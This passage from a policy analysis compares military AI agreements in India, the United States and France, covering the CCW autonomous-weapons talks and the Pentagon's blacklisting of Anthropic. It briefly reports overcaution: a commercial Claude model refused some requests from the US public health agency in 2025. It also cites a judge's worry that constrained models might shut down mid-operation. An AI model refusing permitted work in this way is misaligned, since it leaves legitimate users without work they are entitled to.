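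India also has doubts about the wording. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. India had said a year earlier, in its *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025), that "control" and "judgement" were both subjective and that it was unclear how to quantify them. It preferred "judgement", which in its view already includes command, control and oversight. India pointed out in its September 2025 statement that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019.

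The choice between "judgement" and "control" could make a practical difference. A commander who sends a drone into a defined area for 30 minutes has used judgement, but may have no control after launch. India is right that both terms are vague, but states could define them more precisely by specifying what the person must see and how much time they need, much as air forces specify how long a pilot must rest between flights.

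Critics reply that insisting on consensus gives every member a veto, and that the technology is moving faster than the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the countries that voted against or, like India, abstained that year had been investing heavily in military AI and related technologies. Campaigners also object that the laws of war assume a person makes the decision to attack, so a machine that decides for itself could leave nobody clearly to blame. The critics have a strong case on delay, since the expert group dates from 2016, according to MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, and its main early result was a set of 11 guiding principles in 2019.

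### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

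The members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an agreement, and will decide only afterwards whether it is to be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but that by half past three, after Russian objections, the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International and favours a treaty, but the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), confirms that some countries rejected the word "negotiate".

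The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules. None of the three accounts blames India for the outcome, although it is close to what India had asked for: the talks stay in the CCW, every member keeps a veto, and the form of the agreement remains open. Pakistan, by contrast, had told the conference that its decision would determine the convention's credibility.

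The group should finish its work during Sarvam's agreement, but even a strict treaty might not cover most of what Sarvam has promised. If an officer approves each target, the software is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, even when the officer has only two minutes and a summary to go on. HQ IDS could address this without a treaty by using the joint orders that the chief of defence staff can now issue to set a minimum standard of evidence for all three services and limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

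## How do other governments' military agreements with AI companies compare?

The United States and France have gone further than India by signing contracts that let their armed forces order work from AI companies. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) has published the most it would pay. It has also had a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, over how the armed forces may use the company's models.

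### The Pentagon's contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon would spend the combined $800 million only if it used every option to buy more work, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

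The work is about as vaguely defined as Sarvam's. The Pentagon wanted AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Unlike Sarvam, each American company had a contract, a buyer and a spending ceiling from the start. A $200 million contract was small for OpenAI, which had raised $40 billion a few months earlier. It would be very large for Sarvam, which raised $234 million in June 2026.

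None of the four companies had exclusive rights. In August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was not on the portal because the Pentagon had been trying to get rid of it since March.

### What Anthropic refused

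American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance while these limits were in place.

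In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. The company defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law doesn't address. For example, an analyst might lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read millions of people's posts and compile a file on each person. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it wouldn't have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to watch people in India.

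The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the local news site WFMD. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little for the Pentagon at the time, but it objected to a company having a say in what it might do later.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under missile attack would have to wait for someone at the company to answer the phone.

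### How the dispute became a blacklisting

US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

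Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal notice on 4 March. The same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

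Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive government systems. Hegseth used two of them against Anthropic, one from 2010 and one from 2018. The company therefore had to challenge him in two courts, and it sued in both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

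A federal court in California issued the first final ruling on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had misused the 2010 law. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

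Lin also overturned the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused the two uses. It also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

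Both orders can stand because they concern different laws. On whether Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, the courts simply disagree.

Katsas's worry has some basis even if Anthropic has no remote switch, because a model's training can make it refuse a request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this. But the Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits Gemini, ChatGPT and Sarvam 105B equally well, so it can't justify the Pentagon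 excluding only Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported later that month.

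The legal writer Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The court didn't appear to have decided by early December. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling had lifted the wider bans.

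### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that passed at the beginning of September. On 11 September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

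The court cases may have slowed the move, but it still took more than six months for a department with a budget of roughly a trillion dollars and contracts with three of Anthropic's main rivals. India's armed forces have less money and fewer suppliers. If all three services built their software around Sarvam's models and then fell out with the company, switching would probably take them at least as long.

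Armed forces could prepare for having to switch models by keeping a second one installed and testing both on the same tasks every few months. For example, the Navy could run the same 200 questions through its maintenance assistant with each model. It would then know how much worse the assistant would perform after a switch.

### France and Mistral

France's agreement is closer to what India seems to want. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced that it had awarded a framework agreement to Mistral, the French company whose open model Sarvam adapted in 2025. In French public purchasing, a framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so an army unit can buy Mistral's software under the ministry's existing terms. An Indian unit that wants Sarvam's software still has to go through a separate purchase.

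The French ministry's agreement with Mistral gives the armed forces, the ministry's other departments and some public bodies access to Mistral's models, software and technical help. The public bodies include the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research centre ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, which makes sea charts. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. HQ IDS has a similar role in India, but AMIAD employs engineers who build military AI, so it is better placed to judge what a supplier offers.

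The models are to run on French infrastructure so that the ministry keeps control of its data. As in India, this concerns who controls the machines, and the processors may still be foreign-made.

France has published much less about its agreement's value and restrictions. The ministry doesn't appear to have disclosed the value or said which uses, if any, the contract forbids. The clearest limits come from national policy. In 2021, the ministry's ethics committee advised that France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could develop weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. That policy applies to software from any supplier, and a French government could change it without Mistral's consent.

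### The terms side by side

The American column describes Anthropic's agreement before the dispute.

| | India and Sarvam | United States and Anthropic | France and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | MoU, with separate purchases to follow | Two-year contract | Framework contract for later orders |
| Money | Nothing published | Up to $200 million | Nothing published |
| Exclusive? | Not stated, but the forces work with other suppliers | No, three rivals had similar contracts | Not stated |
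| Where the model runs | "Sovereign infrastructure", details undisclosed | Government systems and partner companies' platforms | French infrastructure |
| Who can change or withdraw it | Not published, but anyone can keep Sarvam's open models | The Pentagon tests and approves each new version, and Anthropic can't alter an installed one | Not published |
| Limits on use | Human oversight of operational decisions | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Contract terms unpublished, national policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons |
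| Published oversight | None specific to the agreement | Court rulings and evidence | Ethics committee's advice, but no reports on this agreement |

The United States looks the most open of the three, but much of this detail became public only because Anthropic sued. The court file includes the emails in which Amodei and Michael exchanged draft clauses. If they had reached a deal in March, outsiders might never have learned exactly what each side wanted.

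The American arrangement for updates is worth copying. Anthropic can't patch an installed model, so it has to supply a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. HQ IDS could ask for the same and keep the old version until the new one has passed. This would also deal with the risk that the Pentagon's lawyers eventually focused on, which was that a supplier could hide something harmful in an update.

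### Should the government or the supplier set the limits?

The case for the government starts with accountability, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's directors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he says it can't expect to become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

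If a headquarters used models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to remember which list applied to which program. A company could also change its list after reconsidering its policy or coming under new ownership. India would have good reason to worry if a new foreign investor could persuade Sarvam to forbid a use in the middle of a war.

But this argument works best when the government has clear rules of its own and someone checks that officials follow them. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law hasn't caught up with the technology. In India, for example, no public rule specifies what an officer must check before accepting a model's recommendation to attack.

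One argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they know their products. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and it objected to autonomous weapons largely because it expected the model to make mistakes. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force not to exceed a certain speed without trying to command it. Officials may also be under pressure to overlook a model's weaknesses, especially during a war or after spending a lot of money on the model.

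Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to justify in this way, because it depended more on a judgement about law and democracy than on how well Claude worked. Elected legislators should make that kind of judgement, but they can only do so if they know about the issue. Anthropic's refusal made it public, while other suppliers were quietly accepting the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of them had raised these concerns.

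Anthropic's case also shows that a supplier's refusal can have little effect, because the Pentagon had three other companies to turn to. Anthropic couldn't have enforced its limits anyway. It couldn't see what military users were doing with Claude, so it would probably never have found out if a soldier had broken the contract's rules.

The fairest arrangement would settle the limits before a contract begins. A supplier should be able to refuse a use and should have to disclose where its model fails. Once it has signed, officers shouldn't need its permission during an operation. The government should publish the main rules and respond to a refusal by buying from another supplier.

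The American government went much further than buying elsewhere. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Other suppliers that expect similar punishment have a strong reason to keep quiet about uses they consider unsafe, and the armed forces would then lose warnings they need.

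### What Sarvam's policy allows

Sarvam doesn't appear to have published a usage policy for defence. Its only public commitment on military use is the phrase about human oversight in its announcement. It hasn't said whether its defence division, Chanakya, would work on weapons that attack without a person's approval, or on software for mass surveillance of Indians. The surveillance question matters because the Army carries out counter-insurgency operations inside India, including in Kashmir.

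Nothing in Sarvam's stated purpose suggests that it would refuse. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its last limits would undermine the reason its founders created the company, whereas Sarvam says in Prokerala's version of the announcement that it "exists to build AI in India, for India". It may therefore see supporting the armed forces as part of its job. Refusing would also be expensive, since the government has paid for much of Sarvam's computing and may own a small stake in it.

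Sarvam would have less power to enforce a limit than a company that keeps its weights secret, because Sarvam's open licence permits military use and it can't take back downloaded copies. If the Army wanted to put the smaller model in a drone that chose its own targets, Sarvam could refuse to adapt the model or provide engineers, but the Army could hire another company to do the work with the public version.

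Sarvam has more control over what it hasn't published, such as versions adapted to military data, parts of its agent software and its next models. Limits in the contracts for these could have some effect. The contracts could state which uses Sarvam won't support, who in the armed forces may approve an exception, and how long Sarvam must keep supporting existing software if the two sides disagree. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still arguing about such terms after Claude had begun running on classified systems.
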